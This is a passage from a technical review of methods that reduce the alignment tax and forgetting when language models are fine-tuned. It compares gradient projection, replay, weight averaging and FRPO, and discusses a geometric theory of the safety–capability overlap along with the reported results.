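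An SFT run that took 1 hour 49 minutes without protection took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay. Projection processed only 11% more tokens, so most of its extra time probably went on handling the gradients. Memory may be a bigger obstacle to projection than time, because each protected direction contains one number for every trained weight. Two directions for a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 28 GB at 2 bytes per number.

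*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu et al., 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. The method projects safety gradients into the null space of general tasks, the directions that leave those tasks unaffected. The paper reports strong safety results using 40% of a public safety dataset and no large mixture of general data.

### The tax as an overlap between directions

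Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a geometric theory that would explain when such methods work. It concerns the vectors that a model computes as it reads a text, rather than the weights. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction $v$ of length 1, and that each capability has a direction too. Together the capabilities span a subspace $C$. Alignment shifts the model's vectors by some amount $\delta$, whose length cannot exceed a budget $B$, and the gain in safety is the inner product of $v$ and $\delta$. The tax rate is the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies inside $C$:

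$$\tau = \lVert P_C\, v \rVert^2$$

Suppose there is one capability, at an angle of 120° to safety, and the budget is 1. Then $\tau = \cos^2 120° = 0.25$. A shift along $v$ raises safety by 1 and lowers capability by 0.5. The best shift that leaves the capability unchanged raises safety by $\sqrt{1-\tau} = 0.87$. Avoiding any capability loss would therefore reduce the safety gain by only 13%.

At an angle of 60°, $\tau$ is again 0.25, but a shift along $v$ now improves the capability by 0.5. Young describes $\tau = 1$ as the case in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability. By the same definitions, though, safety and capability rise together when their directions coincide and conflict only when the directions are opposed. The tax rate measures overlap, but squaring removes the sign, which a developer would also need to know.

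The theory predicts that accidental overlap between unrelated directions shrinks as models get wider. The expected overlap is the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the dimension of the vectors, which is 2.4% for 100 capabilities and 4,096 dimensions. Other overlap should persist because the tasks themselves share skills, as persuasive writing and manipulation do. Measuring the alignment tax on each task across models of different widths in the same family would separate the two kinds of overlap.

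Young presents no experiments, and some existing results fit the theory badly. The averaged Llama model kept 62% of its gain on StrongREJECT but only 22% of its loss on IFEval. If the effects were purely linear, averaging the weights would only shorten the shift, so gains and losses should shrink in the same proportion. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) also casts doubt on how much safety can improve without loss. It found that the directions that strongly affected safety also strongly affected usefulness, and that harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions inside the model.

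### Do conflicting gradients cause the loss?

Projection makes most sense if new training harms old abilities by pushing directly against them. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens when a model learns preferences one after another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and LoRA on one objective and then on another, using four datasets and both orders. During the second stage, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two objectives. A value of −1 means the gradients point in opposite directions, 0 means they are perpendicular, and 1 means they point in the same direction.

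Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs for which the trained model favors the chosen answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means training shifted the model toward the chosen answer no more often than away from it.

| First objective, then second | First objective: after stage 1 | After stage 2 | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | −0.004 |
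| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | −0.007 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 0.000 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | −0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | −0.003 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 | +0.028 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | +0.004 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 | −0.001 |

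The first objective lost 5 to 11 points in five of the eight runs, although the gradients were almost perpendicular in all of them. In the run whose gradients agreed most, accuracy on helpfulness fell by about 10 points while the average reward margin on helpfulness nearly doubled, so large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on many others.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause, but treat this as only suggestive. They measured the gradients at just five to eight points per run, and only on LoRA's added weights. Gradients from small batches are also very noisy, and independent noise pulls the cosine between them towards zero. If only a tenth of each gradient's length were signal, a true cosine of −0.7 would show up as −0.007.

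*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a model can lose old skills even when new updates don't initially conflict with them. It studies the reverse problem, where ordinary fine-tuning destroys a model's safety training, but the geometry is the same. If the model is at its best on an old skill, the gradient for that skill is zero, so no update can conflict with it. The damage then depends on curvature, which is how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away. Moving by 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 100 raises the loss on the old skill by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$.

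They also show that updates that begin perpendicular to the sensitive directions can drift into them, because the gradient of the new task changes as the weights move. Under their assumptions, the drift grows at least with the square of training time and the damage with the fourth power, so doubling a short run could multiply the damage by 16. These are strong assumptions, and one of them is that the curvature of the new task steers the weights towards the sensitive directions.

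Springer and colleagues say that projection methods therefore offer false reassurance. This is slightly overstated for a method that projects every update, since the weights can't drift along a direction that it always blocks. The risk comes from sensitive directions that the reference examples missed, or that have changed since the last calculation. Sun and colleagues' poor result with fixed directions is consistent with this.

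Their good results are harder to reconcile with the tiny cosines in the DPO study. At a cosine of −0.007, projection would remove less than 1% of an update's length and could hardly make a visible difference. The overlap was presumably larger in their runs, which trained all the weights and used different kinds of loss for safety and for the old abilities. A developer could measure the overlap with little compute before deciding whether to use projection.

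### Preparing a model for later training

If curvature does much of the damage, another option is to leave the model where later changes will do little harm. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, build this into the RLHF stage. Their method, FRPO, maximizes the lowest average reward that any nearby model would get:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \pi)\, \le\, \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

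Here $Q$ stands for any model that later fine-tuning might produce, and $\rho$ limits how far that fine-tuning can go. Nobody could train every possible $Q$, but the inner problem has an exact solution. With a setting $\lambda$ in place of $\rho$, it turns the reward term into

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

This quantity penalizes occasional bad answers much more than an average does. Suppose one model always gets a reward of 0.8, while another gets 1 on 85% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.85, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ the first scores 0.80 and the second only 0.37. The reason for the heavier penalty is that later training can easily make a bad answer more common if the model already gives it sometimes. As $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches ordinary GRPO.

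In the clearest test, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with either GRPO or FRPO, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 programming examples with LoRA. Both models scored about 73% on MATH500 before the programming stage. Afterwards, the GRPO model scored 42.3% and the FRPO model with $\lambda = 2$ scored 64.5%. Both reached about 62.5% on a programming test, so the FRPO model's better retention was not due to learning less programming. FRPO stayed at least 11 points ahead of GRPO at every tested value of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 4, but its scores rose and fell irregularly over that range.

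The same pattern held for safety. Models trained with FRPO and then fine-tuned on instructions or school mathematics refused more harmful requests, and they learned the mathematics equally well. FRPO, which looks for flat regions in the space of answers, also did better than a method that looks for them in the space of weights.

FRPO needs no more computation than GRPO, but it protects only the behavior that the reward measures. If a developer uses it for safety training, the model's safe behavior lasts longer. The objective does not protect the facts the model learned in pretraining, so both the RLHF stage and later fine-tuning can still damage that knowledge.

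The table below lists what each remedy requires. It compares the computation with that of the same training without the remedy, or with GRPO for FRPO.

| Remedy | Extra data | Extra memory | Computation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Pretraining text or general examples | Almost none | About 2 times as much | Recovers many old scores, but cancelled the safety training in one DPO test |
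| Alternating SFT and DPO | None beyond the two datasets | Almost none | Nearly the same | Much higher win rates on one 8B model, no clear effect on MMLU |
| Weight averaging | Test questions for choosing $\alpha$ | A stored copy of the old weights | Nearly the same | Good trade-off after preference training, but Harmon and colleagues found it unreliable for longer training |
| Gradient projection | About 200 examples per protected ability | About 14 GB per direction for a 7B model | About 1.6 times as much in SFT | Best overall trade-off in tests on two models, with uneven results across benchmarks |
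| FRPO | None | None | The same | Much less loss of mathematics and safety after later fine-tuning, no protection for knowledge outside the reward |
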